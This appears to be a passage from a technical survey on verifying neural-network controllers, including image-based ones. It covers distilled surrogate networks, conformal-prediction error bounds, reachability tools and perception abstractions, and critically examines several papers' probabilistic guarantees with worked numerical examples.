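The sample counts in the previous section grow exponentially with the number of state variables because the estimated set has to come close to every reachable state. If the set only has to contain the trajectory from one new random initial state with 95% probability, 19 simulations can be enough, regardless of the number of state variables. This weaker guarantee makes sampling practical for controllers too large to verify directly, such as networks that steer from camera images.

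*Bridging Dimensions* (Geng, Baldauf and colleagues, 2023) verifies an image-based controller by training small networks to imitate it, computing sound reach tubes for those networks, and widening the tubes to allow for the difference between the networks and the controller. The bound on that difference comes from samples, unlike the proved error bound for the polynomial surrogates described earlier.

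### Training a controller that a verifier can handle

The large controllers take a 64-by-64 image and a velocity as input, and have ten or twelve convolutional layers. The small ones take the plant's state as input and have two layers of 20 neurons. The method has five steps.

1. Simulate the large controller from random initial states in a region, record the state and control at every step, and train a small network on these pairs.
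2. Compute a sound reach tube for the small controller.
3. Run new simulations to bound the difference between the two controllers.
4. Widen the tube by this bound and check whether its final set lies inside the goal.
5. Where the large controller succeeds in simulation but the check fails, retrain the small network or split the region, and repeat.

Step 1 is a form of knowledge distillation, in which a small network learns from the outputs of a large one. This step requires the true state behind each image, so Geng and colleagues assume access to a test facility with extra position sensors. They also assume that each state always produces the same image. The reachability analysis uses no images.

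The small network should imitate the large one closely and have a small Lipschitz constant, because a large constant makes the tube loose. These aims can conflict. At each training step, the algorithm computes one gradient for the imitation error and another for the Lipschitz constant. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, it moves in the direction halfway between them. Otherwise, it follows the imitation gradient after removing the part that would increase the Lipschitz constant.

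For step 2, Geng and colleagues use POLAR, which encloses the network's output in a Taylor model (a polynomial of the state plus an error interval) and passes it to Flow* for the plant step. In step 5, they retrain the network with a lower limit on its Lipschitz constant if the tube is too loose. If the sampled difference is too large, they halve the region along every axis and train a separate network for each piece.

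### How 60 simulations give a 95% bound

The bound in step 3 comes from conformal prediction. Simulate both controllers from k random initial states, measure one error per state, and sort the errors. For a failure probability α, the bound is the error of rank

r = ⌈(k + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up.

The k errors and the error of a new random state are independent draws from the same distribution, so the new error is equally likely to take any of the k + 1 places in the sorted order. It is among the r smallest with probability r/(k + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The argument holds for any shape of error distribution and any number of state variables.

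| Calibration samples | Rank for α = 0.05 | Probability that a new error is within the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19 | no finite bound |
| 19 | 19 | 95% |
| 60 | 58 | 95.1% |
| 99 | 95 | 95% |

With 18 samples, the formula sets the bound to the 19th smallest error, which does not exist. Lindemann and colleagues handle this case by adding infinity to the list of errors, which makes the bound infinite. They also note that when the errors have a continuous distribution, the coverage exceeds 1 − α by at most 1/(k + 1), so the bound is rarely much larger than necessary.

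Geng and colleagues use 60 samples per region, which lets them discard the two largest errors. The 95% is an average over possible calibration samples, and a particular set of 60 can give lower coverage. The bound covers less than 90% of new states exactly when at most two of the 60 samples fall among the worst 10% of errors, which happens about 5% of the time. The pendulum test below has 64 regions, so we should expect about three to have such a bound.

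The retraining in step 5 can also bias the bound. In the pseudocode, the algorithm retries any region whose bound exceeds a threshold. Even if it draws new samples each time, this favours rounds whose samples happened to miss the large errors. Calibrating one final time on new samples after all training and splitting are finished would remove this bias.

### Widening the tube or widening the control

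Geng and colleagues measure the difference between the controllers in two ways. One is the trajectory error, the largest distance at any time step between the two controllers' trajectories from the same initial state. If the conformal bound on this error is β, the tool computes the small controller's tube and then widens every set in it by β.

The action error is the largest difference between the two controllers' outputs. If its bound is γ, the tool adds the interval [−γ, γ] to the small controller's output at every step and carries the result through the plant's equations.

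The action version usually gives a looser tube because it allows for the worst-case error at every step. Suppose the small controller is u = −0.5x from the first section, which halves the state at each step, and the large controller's output differs from it by an error that alternates between +0.1 and −0.1. The two trajectories stay within 0.1 of each other. But the tube has to allow for an error of +0.1 at every step, so it extends up to 0.2 beyond the small controller's trajectory.

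### At which state should the action error be measured?

The paper gives two versions of the action error. In the formal definitions, each controller runs its own trajectory, and the error compares their outputs at the same time but at different states. In the pseudocode, only the large controller runs, and the error compares both controllers' outputs at the state reached.

The choice matters even in one dimension. Suppose the plant is x⁺ = x + u with initial state x = 1, the small controller is u = −0.5x, and the large controller is u = 0.225 − 0.625x.

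| Step | State under large controller | State under small controller | Action error at separate states | Action error at the same state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.18 |

When the two controllers are compared at separate states, the error never exceeds 0.1. Adding this error to the small controller's system gives x⁺ = 0.5x + d with |d| ≤ 0.1, whose reachable sets are [0.4, 0.6] after one step and [0.1, 0.4] after two. But the large controller brings the state to 0.45 after two steps, which is outside the second set. With the same-state error bound of 0.18, the second set is [−0.02, 0.52], which contains 0.45.

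If the tool measures the error between the two controllers' outputs at the same state, containment follows as it did for the polynomial surrogates. As long as the bound γ holds, the large controller's output equals the small controller's output at that state plus a disturbance the tool has allowed for.

The separate-state error can also give a valid tube, but only if the tool ignores which control belongs to which state. It would take the range of the small controller's outputs over the whole current set, widen it by γ, and combine every control in the widened range with every state. In the example, the second set is then [0, 0.5], which contains 0.45. Interval bounds were so loose in the first section because they also ignored which control belongs to which state.

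The paper's formal definition of the widened set leaves out the link between state and control, so it is consistent with the separate-state error. But the paper describes an implementation that widens the error interval of the Taylor model, which preserves the link and requires the same-state error from the pseudocode.

### Results on three control problems

Geng and colleagues tested whether an inverted pendulum, a mountain car (an underpowered car that must climb a hill) and a cart balancing a pole are in a goal region after 30, 60 and 20 steps, respectively. They divided each initial set into small cells and counted a cell as safe if ten random simulations from it all reached the goal. The table shows the percentage of safe cells that each method verified, with α = 0.05. The baseline applies conformal prediction directly to the large controller.

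| Method | Pendulum | Mountain car | Cartpole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal prediction only | 65.6 | 46.9 | 67.0 |
| Trajectory error, one small network | 46.6 | 72.2 | 72.3 |
| Trajectory error, several networks | 79.4 | 72.1 | 74.5 |
| Action error, one small network | 6.0 | 10.5 | 65.5 |
| Action error, several networks | 40.5 | 26.6 | 72.4 |

With several networks (four for the pendulum and cartpole, ten for the mountain car), the trajectory version verifies more than the baseline on all three problems. This is probably because the 60 simulations describe a whole region, while the tubes can differ between the much smaller cells within it. The action version verifies less than the trajectory version on all three, and much less on the pendulum and mountain car.

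Each set of verification runs took about six hours, which is long for problems with two or four state variables. When Geng and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the pendulum's state before generating the image, the trajectory version verified only 52.7% of the safe cells.

Precision, the percentage of verified cells that were safe in simulation, was 96.2% at worst and above 99% in most cases. But ten simulations can easily miss a small unsafe part of a cell. If 5% of a cell's initial states fail, all ten simulations succeed about 60% of the time, so the cell counts as safe.

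The conformal bound doesn't guarantee at least 95% precision, although Geng and colleagues treat it as if it does. A pendulum region contains 625 cells, and the bound may fail on 5% of its initial states, equivalent to about 31 cells. If the tool verifies only 62 of the region's cells as safe and those 31 are among them, half of its "safe" verdicts could be wrong.

Some of the published counts are also inconsistent. The stated grid steps would give 1,400 cells for the mountain car and 5,000 for the cartpole, but the paper reports 14,000 and 50,000 verification runs.

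### From a random initial state to every initial state

The paper aims to show that the large controller reaches the goal from every initial state. According to its theorems, the widened tube contains the large controller's entire reach tube with probability at least 1 − α. The proof starts from the conformal bound, which covers one new random state, and invalidly applies the same probability to all states together.

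With 60 calibration samples, the bound is the 58th smallest error, so unless there are ties, two of the sampled states have errors above it. The bound therefore can't hold for every initial state. The widened tube may still contain all the trajectories, but only if the reachability analysis happens to overestimate the reachable set by enough to cover the larger errors.

A one-step example shows that the theorem itself can fail. Suppose the initial set is [0, 1], the small controller moves x to 0.5x, and the large one moves it to 0.6x. The error is 0.1x, so the 58th smallest of 60 random errors is below 0.1. Widening the small controller's reachable set, [0, 0.5], by that error gives an upper edge below 0.6. But the large controller reaches 0.6 from x = 1, so the widened set never contains the whole reachable set. It does contain the next state of a random initial state about 99% of the time.

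The method establishes that the large controller's trajectory stays inside the widened tube with probability at least 95% when the initial state is drawn from the sampling distribution, here uniform. This guarantee does not apply to each initial state individually, so trajectories from a particular state may leave the tube every time. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite et al., 2025) states its guarantee in this weaker form, for a random initial state and random perception noise.

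Splitting the initial set raises a similar issue. If every region has its own 95% bound, a random state from the whole initial set is still covered with probability 95%. But these bounds don't guarantee a 95% probability that 64 random trajectories, one from each pendulum region, all stay inside their tubes. A simple way to guarantee this is to allow each region a failure probability of 0.05/64, which requires at least 1,279 samples per region instead of 60.

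### Learning the whole trajectory map

The tubes in *Bridging Dimensions* still rely on the plant's equations. The method in *Statistical Reachability Analysis of Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems under Distribution Shift* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2024) needs only a simulator. It trains one ReLU network to predict the entire trajectory from the initial state, so the network replaces both the controller and the plant. For a quadcopter with 12 state variables and 100 time steps, the network has 1,200 outputs.

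A sound tool, NNV, then computes an outer approximation of everything the network can predict from the initial set. Closed-loop tubes loosen over time because the set from one step is fed into the next. This analysis doesn't have to do that, because the network predicts all the time steps at once.

The last step widens this set to allow for prediction errors. The score for a trajectory is

R = max(α₁|e₁|, α₂|e₂|, …, α₁₂₀₀|e₁₂₀₀|),

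where e_j is the error in output j, and α_j is a scaling factor that puts quantities such as positions and rotation speeds on a common scale. If the conformal bound on R is R*, all 1,200 errors satisfy |e_j| ≤ R*/α_j together with the stated probability, and the tool widens output j by R*/α_j.

Using one score for the whole trajectory takes far fewer calibration samples than bounding each output separately. An earlier method did the latter and had to divide the allowed failure probability by 1,200. Hashemi and colleagues calculate that the earlier method would need at least 24 million samples for 99.99% coverage of the quadcopter's trajectories. The single score needs about 10,000, and they used 20,000.

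They also change the loss function used to train the network. The usual loss is the mean squared error, but here a few large errors determine how far the set has to widen, so theirs targets a high quantile of R, such as its 95th percentile.

The quadcopter has a neural controller and Gaussian noise, which is unbounded, so no bounded set can contain every possible trajectory and any method can offer at most a probabilistic guarantee. Training took about two hours and the reachability analysis took 160 seconds. The final set contained all 10,000 new trajectories. In a two-dimensional test with a 95% target, the error bound held for 95.05% of new trajectories, and the final set contained 96.31%. The second figure is slightly higher because the set computation is loose, so the final set contains some trajectories whose errors exceed the bound.

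### Smaller networks and tilted error boxes

A network with 1,200 outputs is slow to train and too large for NNV's exact method, so the quadcopter analysis used a looser approximation. *PCA-DDReach* (Hashemi, Lindemann and Deshmukh, 2025) divides the time horizon into segments and trains a separate small network for each. Each network predicts its segment directly from the initial state, so errors don't build up from one segment to the next. With one time step per segment, the quadcopter needs 100 networks. Each has a single hidden layer of 24 neurons and takes 1.4 seconds to analyze exactly.

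The other change is to the shape of the error box, which in the 2024 method is centred on zero and has sides parallel to the axes. PCA-DDReach instead fits the box to the errors of each segment, as follows.

1. Compute the mean and covariance of the prediction errors on the training data.
2. Move the centre of the box to the mean and turn its sides to match the principal components, which are the main directions in which the errors spread.
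3. Scale each side by the largest training error in its direction.
4. Use new calibration trajectories to find one factor by which to enlarge or shrink all the boxes.

Rotating the box makes it tighter for the same reason that ReachLipBnB's tilted bounds fit a tilted reachable set better. The calibration trajectories in step 4 have to be new because the first three steps fitted the boxes to the training data.

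Hashemi and colleagues report tighter sets for the quadcopter than with the 2024 method, but they show this in plots without quantifying the reduction. PCA-DDReach also handled a quadcopter trajectory with 5,000 time steps and a powertrain model with 27 state variables and 4,000 time steps. To save training time, the researchers trained networks only for every tenth time step and interpolated between them. The powertrain's initial set was too large for exact analysis, even with the small networks.

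### What sound analysis adds when the plant is learned

In these methods, the reachability tool proves properties of a network fitted to data, not of the plant. The proof in the 2024 paper shows why this is still useful. By the conformal bound, a new trajectory is probably close to the network's prediction for its initial state. Obtaining one fixed set for all trajectories requires a set that contains the prediction for every initial state, and sound analysis provides it. A hull of sampled predictions could miss some predictions, so a trajectory might leave the final set even though its prediction error was within the bound. The stated probability wouldn't account for such cases.

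Conformal prediction could give the same coverage without a reachability tool. Given any sampled hull, one can simulate new trajectories, measure how far each one goes outside the hull, and widen the hull by the distance of rank r. A new random trajectory then lies in the widened hull with probability at least 1 − α.

The advantage of the sound tool is that only the bound on the prediction error depends on samples. If the deployed system starts near the edge of the initial set more often than the simulations did, the calibration of the widened hull no longer applies, and the hull may have missed the edge. The network's outer approximation still contains the prediction for every initial state, so only the error bound has to be estimated again. If an error bound could be proved for every initial state and every permitted disturbance, the outer approximation widened by that bound would be certain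 to contain every trajectory.

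## How can a camera-based control loop be verified without a model of its images?

The surrogates in *Bridging Dimensions* replace the entire image-based controller. Many robots instead use a perception network to estimate a few quantities from each camera image, such as a car's distance from the lane centre, and a separate controller to compute the steering from that estimate. Reachability tools can already handle the controller and the plant, so only the step from the true state to the estimate needs replacing.

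One step of such a loop is

x⁺ = f(x, π(h(s(x, e)))).

The sensor s produces an image from the state x and the environment e, which includes lighting, weather and road surface. The network h computes the estimate, π is the controller and f is the plant. The network is large but known. The sensor is the obstacle, because nobody has an equation for how a road looks from every position in every light. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) concludes that trying to prove anything mathematically about the sensor makes no sense.

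Network verifiers often avoid modeling the sensor by letting each pixel vary within a small range. This doesn't suit a moving camera, because a slight change of angle can alter every pixel, as Estornell, Jung and Everett (2025) point out in *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations*. Ranges that allow for such a change would be too wide to prove anything.

### Replacing the camera with a set of estimates

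A perception abstraction M assigns a set of possible estimates to each state and environment. It is valid if the set always contains the real estimate:

h(s(x, e)) ∈ M(x, e) for every x and e.

The abstract loop may use any estimate in the set, so its next state can be f(x, π(z)) for any z in M(x, e).

If M is valid, the abstract loop can follow every real trajectory. Both loops start in the same state. If the abstract loop can be in the real loop's state at time t, it can also use the real estimate at that state, which belongs to M, and both loops then move to the same next state. By induction, the abstract loop can match the real loop's state at every time. So if the abstract loop can't reach an unsafe state, the real loop can't either.

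The proof uses M only at the states along one trajectory. The trajectory therefore stays in the abstract reach tube if M contains the estimates made along it, even if M is wrong elsewhere. This lets some of the methods below attach a probability to a trajectory.

If M contains every conceivable estimate, it is valid but useless. The smallest valid M contains only the real estimate, but constructing it requires knowing s. A common compromise is for M to contain every estimate within an error bound of the true value.

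### When one error bound is too coarse

Suppose a robot drives down a corridor and reaches a doorway after five steps. Its offset x from the centre line is at most 1 in either direction at the start, and it hits the door frame if the offset exceeds 0.25 at step five. The camera estimates the offset as x + v, and the controller corrects half of the estimated offset, so

x⁺ = x − 0.5(x + v) = 0.5x − 0.5v.

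The error v can reach 0.4 when the robot is more than 0.5 from the centre, but it never exceeds 0.1 when the robot is closer.

With a single bound of 0.4, a set of half-width r becomes one of half-width 0.5r + 0.2. The half-width never falls below 0.4, so the proof fails however long the corridor is. With two regional bounds, the outer part of the set still follows that formula, but states within 0.5 of the centre move to within 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.3 of it.

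| Step | Half-width, one bound | Half-width, two bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

At step three the whole set lies in the accurate region, so the smaller bound applies from then on and the robot fits through the doorway.

A separate bound for each time step would work equally well here, because every trajectory has entered the accurate region by step three. It works less well when robots pass a blurry stretch at different times, because the bound must be large at every step when any robot might be there.

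If both regional bounds are proved, the result is a proof. The remaining question is how to get such bounds for a real camera.

### Starting from the errors that the controller tolerates

Hsieh and colleagues start with the controller. They assume an invariant, a set of states that the loop never leaves when the controller receives the true values. They then compute how wrong an estimate of those values can be before the next state falls outside the set.

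1. Divide the invariant into regions.
2. In each region, use linear regression to predict the network's estimate from the true value. This captures any systematic bias.
3. Find the smallest distance between this prediction and an estimate that would take the system out of the invariant in one step.
4. Let M contain all estimates closer to the prediction than that distance.

For the corridor with the invariant |x| ≤ 1 and an unbiased camera, the tolerable error can be computed without any images. At x = 1, the robot stays inside as long as the error is at most 1. Within 0.5 of the centre, it can tolerate errors of up to 1.5.

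The abstract loop is safe by construction, and Hsieh's group confirms this by running the verification tool CBMC on C code for the controller and plant. But the construction doesn't guarantee that M is valid, because the real estimates can fall outside its sets. The group therefore measures precision, the share of test estimates that fall inside the sets. In simulations of a lane-keeping car and a robot that scouts rows of corn, precision exceeded 90% under some conditions but was poor in parts of the state space.

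Hsieh and colleagues attribute the poor matches to a strict invariant. A standard choice requires that the tracking error never increases. In the corridor this means |0.5x − 0.5v| ≤ |x|, which guarantees safety only for camera errors up to |x|. This allows no camera error at the centre line, even though the robot is farthest from both walls there.

The experiments draw the state and environment of each test image uniformly at random. Hsieh and colleagues warn against treating precision as the probability that the system is safe. If errors are independent, a precision of 99% would mean that all 100 estimates in a 100-step drive fall inside their sets only 37% of the time, even with a realistic distribution. An estimate outside its set isn't necessarily harmful, though, because the worst state in the region determines the size of the set.

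### Learning the missing sensor

In *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2022) train a generative adversarial network to produce images from the state and a few numbers that represent variation in appearance. Connecting its generator to the image-based controller gives one network with few inputs, which tools for state-based controllers can analyse.

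The resulting proof is deterministic and covers every image that the generator can produce from the permitted inputs. It also holds for the real camera if, for every state, some generated image leads to the same estimate as the real one, so the generator doesn't need to reproduce real images pixel by pixel.

Training an image generator on samples does not prove that it can produce every image the camera might capture. If the generator never produces the glare that shifts a real estimate by 0.4 near the doorway, the tool may use an error bound of 0.1 and certify a drive that ends in a collision. Estornell and colleagues note that sets computed with learned image models may therefore not be true outer approximations.

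### Calibrating error bounds region by region

In their 2025 paper, Geng and colleagues estimate regional error bounds from recorded trajectories of the full loop. They need the true state at every recorded step, but no model of the images.

1. Record trajectories and divide them into two groups.
2. Use the first group to choose regions and to divide the permitted failure probability α among them.
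3. For each trajectory in the second group, find the largest error in each region it visits. Apply the conformal rank formula from the previous section to these errors, which gives a bound η_i that may fail with probability α_i.
4. Compute a sound reach tube for the plant and controller, allowing an error of up to η_i in region i.

**Choosing the regions.** The regions are boxes formed by cuts along the axes. The method gives each candidate partition the score

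Σ_i w_i η_i Σ γᵗ,

where w_i is the number of recorded states in region i, and the inner sum runs over those states, each recorded at some time t. Lower scores are better. With γ = 0.9, early errors count more, since they have more time to inflate the tube. The number of visits enters twice, through w_i and through the inner sum. A region with ten times as many states therefore carries about 100 times the weight.

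Moving a cut transfers states abruptly from one region to another, so gradient methods don't work well on this score. The search instead uses a genetic algorithm, which starts with 1,000 random partitions and runs for 100 generations. In each generation, it keeps the better half, then refills the population by mixing the cuts and failure probabilities of two survivors and altering some at random. The search uses separate trajectories so that the calibration data isn't used to choose the partition.

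Each η_i is calibrated on the largest error during a visit, which bounds all the errors in that visit, so η_i applies to whole trajectories. The α_i add up to α, so by the union bound, the probability that a trajectory's errors exceed at least one regional bound is at most α.

Splitting into more regions means that the rank formula can ignore fewer of the largest errors in each one. With 1,500 calibration trajectories, α = 0.05 and one region, it ignores the 74 largest errors. With seven regions that all trajectories visit and equal shares of α, it ignores only the nine largest in each region. More regions help only if the errors differ enough between regions to outweigh this loss.

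The tool Verisig computes the tube by propagating Taylor models through the loop. When a set crosses a boundary between regions, Verisig must follow each part separately with its own error bound, so the number of branches can grow exponentially. If the number of branches exceeds a limit, the method groups those whose bounding boxes have nearby centres and replaces each group with one set that contains them all. Merging is sound but makes the tube looser.

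The final claim is that a new trajectory stays in the tube at every step with probability at least 1 − α. The trajectory's initial state and its sequence of perception errors are both random, and the errors within a trajectory may depend on one another in any way.

#### Mountain car and racing car

The first test uses a mountain car whose network estimates the position from a 400-by-600 image. The network was trained on sharp images, but the test images are blurred, so its errors vary strongly with position. Of the 4,000 trajectories of 90 steps, 500 were used to choose the regions, 1,500 to calibrate the bounds and 2,000 to test them. The target was 95%. The comparison method fits a bound to each time step, and the table shows the best of its four runs.

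| Error bounds | Sum of tube widths | Largest width | Time | Test trajectories within bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 h | 95.1% |
| 4 regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 h | 95.4% |
| 7 regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 h | 95.2% |
| Per time step | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 h | 94.2% |

Using seven regions reduces the total width by 21% compared with the time-based bounds but takes over five times as long. Using only two regions is much worse than using time-based bounds. These rows use equal failure probabilities for all regions, and letting the genetic algorithm choose the probabilities changed the total width by less than 4%.

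The paper also states that the analysis divided the initial positions into 200 intervals of length 0.0001. Together they would cover only a fifth of the stated initial range, so either a figure is wrong or the tubes leave out most of the range.

The second test is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a corner using 21 LiDAR distance readings. A particle filter combines the network's output with earlier readings, so the estimate depends on more than the current state and environment. Calibrating on whole trajectories accounts for this. The controller always steers fully left or fully right, depending on the sign of the estimated error. Whenever the sign is uncertain, Verisig has to follow both steering directions.

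Regional bounds help less here. With nine regions, the tube's total area was 2.456 square metres and its closest approach to a wall was 20.95 cm. The best figures for time-based bounds were 2.469 square metres and 19.99 cm, from two different runs. The limit on branches mattered more:

| Maximum branches | Tube area | Distance to wall | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 3.885 m² | 8.99 cm | 49 h |
| 100 | 2.614 m² | 20.95 cm | 109 h |
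| 300 | 2.456 m² | 20.95 cm | 213 h |
| 500 | 2.446 m² | 20.95 cm | 336 h |

The car is closest to the wall just after the corner, before the tool has to merge many branches. The tool therefore proves the same clearance with a limit of 100 as with a limit of 500, and takes a third of the time.

### Keeping the frequencies of errors

With an error bound, a rare large error counts as much as a common one, because the abstract loop can make that error at every step. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) keep track of how often each error occurs.

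1. Divide the states and the estimates into small tiles.
2. In each state tile, count how often each estimate occurs and compute a confidence interval for its probability. For example, 20 occurrences in 200 images give a 95% interval of about 6% to 15%.
3. For each pair of state and estimate tiles, use the controller and plant to list the state tiles that the system may enter next.
4. Run a probabilistic model checker. It finds the lowest probability of meeting the requirement, over all probabilities in the intervals and all choices among the listed tiles.

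The result is an interval Markov decision process. Its guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − α over the draw of the data, a random trajectory meets the requirement with probability at least 1 − β. The model draws a new environment at every step of a trajectory.

In one experiment, an agent headed for a waypoint whose position it could only estimate. From ten starting points, the verified success probability ranged from 0.69 to 0.84. The verified probability can be far below the true rate. In a related test, every simulated run succeeded, but the model checker guaranteed a success probability of only 58%. For a mountain car with noisy images, the verified probability was 0.9991, but the car started at position 0.2 at top speed, about four steps from the goal at 0.45 and already past the hard part of the climb.

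The theorem assumes that the abstraction contains the real system's behaviour with confidence 1 − α, but the published algorithms don't fully establish this. They divide α among the estimates within a tile but not among the tiles. With 576 tiles and α = 0.05, about 29 tiles could have a wrong interval on average. They also compute no interval for an estimate that never occurred in a tile's samples, although an estimate with a 1% probability will be absent from 200 samples about 13% of the time. Finally, they find the next tiles by testing only the corners of each tile, but a controller that switches between actions may take an action inside the tile that it takes at none of the corners.

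Peper and colleagues report that their abstractions covered all the real trajectories they tested, but this is only evidence from samples. Three changes would close these gaps: dividing α among all the tiles as well, adding intervals for unseen estimates, and using sound reachability for each step. The first two would widen the abstraction and lower the verified probabilities.

### Bounding the pixels of a known scene

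A sound abstraction is possible when the images follow known rules. Estornell and colleagues describe a scene as a background and several objects, each with its own picture and a mask that marks its pixels. The state determines how each object moves. In Acrobot, a simulated robot with two linked arms, the second arm rotates with its own joint and shifts with the end of the first arm. With one object, each pixel of the final image is

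a · (object) + (1 − a) ·,

where a is the value of the moved mask at that pixel.

The method first bounds each pixel of each moving object by linear functions of the object's rotation and shift. The tool DeepG samples the motion to find tight candidate bounds, then refines them until they provably hold over the whole range. Linear bound propagation then combines the objects into one image and carries the bounds through the controller.

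Linear functions preserve relations between pixels. Suppose a bright bar slides from one pixel to the next as x goes from 0 to 1, so the two pixels have brightness 1 − x and x. Their sum is always 1, whereas it could be anything from 0 to 2 if each pixel varied independently between 0 and 1.

The method reduces the controller's output to an interval before the plant step, so it loses the link between control and state, as interval bounds did in the first section.

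The experiments cover a pendulum, a cart balancing a pole and Acrobot, with six-layer controllers that read colour images of up to 100 by 100 pixels. Bounding one image of that size took 4 seconds for the pendulum, 17 for the cart and 26 for Acrobot. The tubes were useful for several time steps before they became loose. On Acrobot they loosened faster with larger images, but each image size had its own controller, so the image size may not be the cause.

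The method is deterministic, and its result is a proof if the scene description is exact. The proof requires knowing the plant's equations, every object that can appear, what each looks like and how it moves with the state. A simulator that draws its images from such a description meets these conditions. A real camera also records shadows, reflections and objects the description omits. Changes in brightness and contrast could be added as parameters, but the experiments include only motion. Estornell and colleagues say real-world use would need additional guarantees linking the simulation to reality.

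### How the same glare enters each guarantee

Suppose low sun makes every camera estimate wrong in 1% of drives, and a ten-step drive ends in a collision if two consecutive estimates are wrong. The true collision rate is then 1%. Each method handles these drives differently.

| Method | What is random | Effect of the glare |
|---|---|---|
| Hsieh and colleagues | state and environment of a test image | about 1% of test estimates may fall outside the sets |
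| Katz and colleagues | nothing | missing unless the generator can produce it |
| Geng and colleagues | whole trajectory | affected drives may leave the tube, within the permitted 5% |
| Peper and colleagues | the data, then a trajectory with a new environment at each step | looks like independent errors |
| Estornell and colleagues | nothing | outside the scene description |

If errors with a probability of 1% were independent, two in a row would occur in at most 9 × 0.01² = 0.09% of ten-step drives. A model that draws a new environment at every step could therefore certify a collision rate below 0.1%, less than a tenth of the true rate, even with perfect estimates of every error frequency. This problem doesn't arise in the mountain car experiment, which draws new noise for each image. For lasting conditions such as glare, the model would need an extra state variable that records the condition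 and stays constant during the drive.

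## Which part of the final claim is proved and which part is probable?

When a premise rests on samples, the final claim combines a proof with a probability. Suppose a reachability tool proves that a robot is safe on any drive whose camera errors all stay below 0.1, and calibration data show that a random drive meets this condition with probability at least 95%. A random drive is then safe with probability at least 95%.

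In general, if a sound analysis proves that an error bound E implies safety, and E holds with probability at least 1 − α, then

P(safe) ≥ P(E holds) ≥ 1 − α.

Geng and colleagues use this inference in their 2025 paper to turn bounds on perception error into a claim about trajectories. A trajectory can leave their reach tube at a given step only if some perception error at or before that step exceeded its bound. The chance that a trajectory leaves the tube is therefore no larger than the chance that some error exceeds its bound.

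The proof carries α unchanged from the premise to the conclusion, so splitting the initial set more finely can't raise a probability of 95%. The true probability of safety may be higher, because a drive with a large error can still end safely, but the inference doesn't count such drives as safe.

A tighter analysis can still help by proving safety for larger errors. Suppose the 95th smallest of 99 calibration errors is 0.10 and the largest is 0.16. A tool that can prove safety only for errors up to 0.10 supports a claim of 95%, while one that can prove it up to 0.16 supports a claim of 99%, provided the team chose to use the largest error before seeing the data.

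### Coverage varies from one calibration set to the next

The 95% from conformal prediction is an average over draws of both the calibration data and the new case. Once a team has drawn its calibration data, the error bound and its coverage (the share of new cases within the bound) are both fixed, but nobody knows the coverage.

For continuous errors, Lindemann and colleagues give the distribution of this coverage. With 99 samples and rank 95, it is a beta distribution with parameters 95 and 5. The coverage is below c exactly when at most four of the 99 calibration errors fall among the largest 1 − c of all errors, so

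P(coverage < c) = Σ C(99, j) (1 − c)^j c^(99−j), summed over j = 0 to 4,

where C(99, j) is the number of ways to choose j samples from 99. This gives a 44% chance that the coverage is below 95%, and a 2.5% chance that it is below 90%.

| Calibration samples | Rank | Average coverage | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets | Chance of coverage below 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 19 | 95% | 85% to 99.7% | 38% |
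| 99 | 95 | 95% | 91% to 98% | 44% |
| 999 | 950 | 95% | 94% to 96% | 48% |

More samples don't make a shortfall rarer, but they make it smaller.

A team that wants a guarantee for its own calibration set has to state a confidence as well as a coverage. With 99 samples, using the 98th smallest error as the bound instead of the 95th gives at least 95% coverage with 96% confidence. Reaching 95% coverage with 95% confidence takes at least 59 samples, with the largest error as the bound, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05.

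Lindemann's group also gives simpler formulas for this kind of guarantee. For coverage 1 − δ, confidence 1 − β and K samples, one of them replaces the quantile level 1 − δ with

1 − δ + √(ln(1/β)/(2K)).

With δ = β = 0.05 and 99 samples, the new level is 1.07, so the bound is infinite. This formula needs 639 samples to return a finite bound, and a variant designed for small δ needs 343. The binomial calculation above needs far fewer samples.

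In the 2025 mountain car experiment, between 94.7% and 96.1% of test trajectories stayed within their error bounds across the 12 versions with regional bounds, and five versions fell below the 95% target. With 1,500 calibration and 2,000 test trajectories, chance can easily produce the largest shortfall, 0.3 percentage points, so these results don't contradict the guarantee.

### How several probabilities combine

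Suppose a proof needs both a bound on camera error and a bound on wind, and each holds with probability 0.95. Each bound fails on 5% of drives, so at least one fails on at most 10% of drives, and both hold with probability at least 0.90. This is the union bound, and it doesn't require the failures to be independent. The joint probability is 0.9025 if the failures are independent and 0.95 if the two bounds always fail on the same drives. To guarantee a joint probability of at least 0.95, a team can calibrate each bound to 0.975.

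Now suppose a tool splits the initial set into 16 cells and calibrates a separate error bound for each, at 0.99. If 16 robots start at random, one in each cell, the probability that all of them respect their bounds is at least

1 − 16 × 0.01 = 0.84.

But a single random initial state lies in only one cell. If p_i is the probability that it lies in cell i, the probability that it respects its bound is at least

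Σ p_i × 0.99 = 0.99,

because the p_i add up to 1. The number of bounds that one trajectory relies on determines which calculation applies. A trajectory starts in one cell of the initial set, so it keeps 0.99. If it may cross 16 regions with separate bounds on the way, it needs all of them to hold, and only 0.84 remains. This is why the 2025 method has to divide α among its regions. On the racing car, 96.6% to 97.7% of test trajectories stayed within the regional bounds, and Geng and colleagues attribute the excess over 95% to the caution of the union bound.

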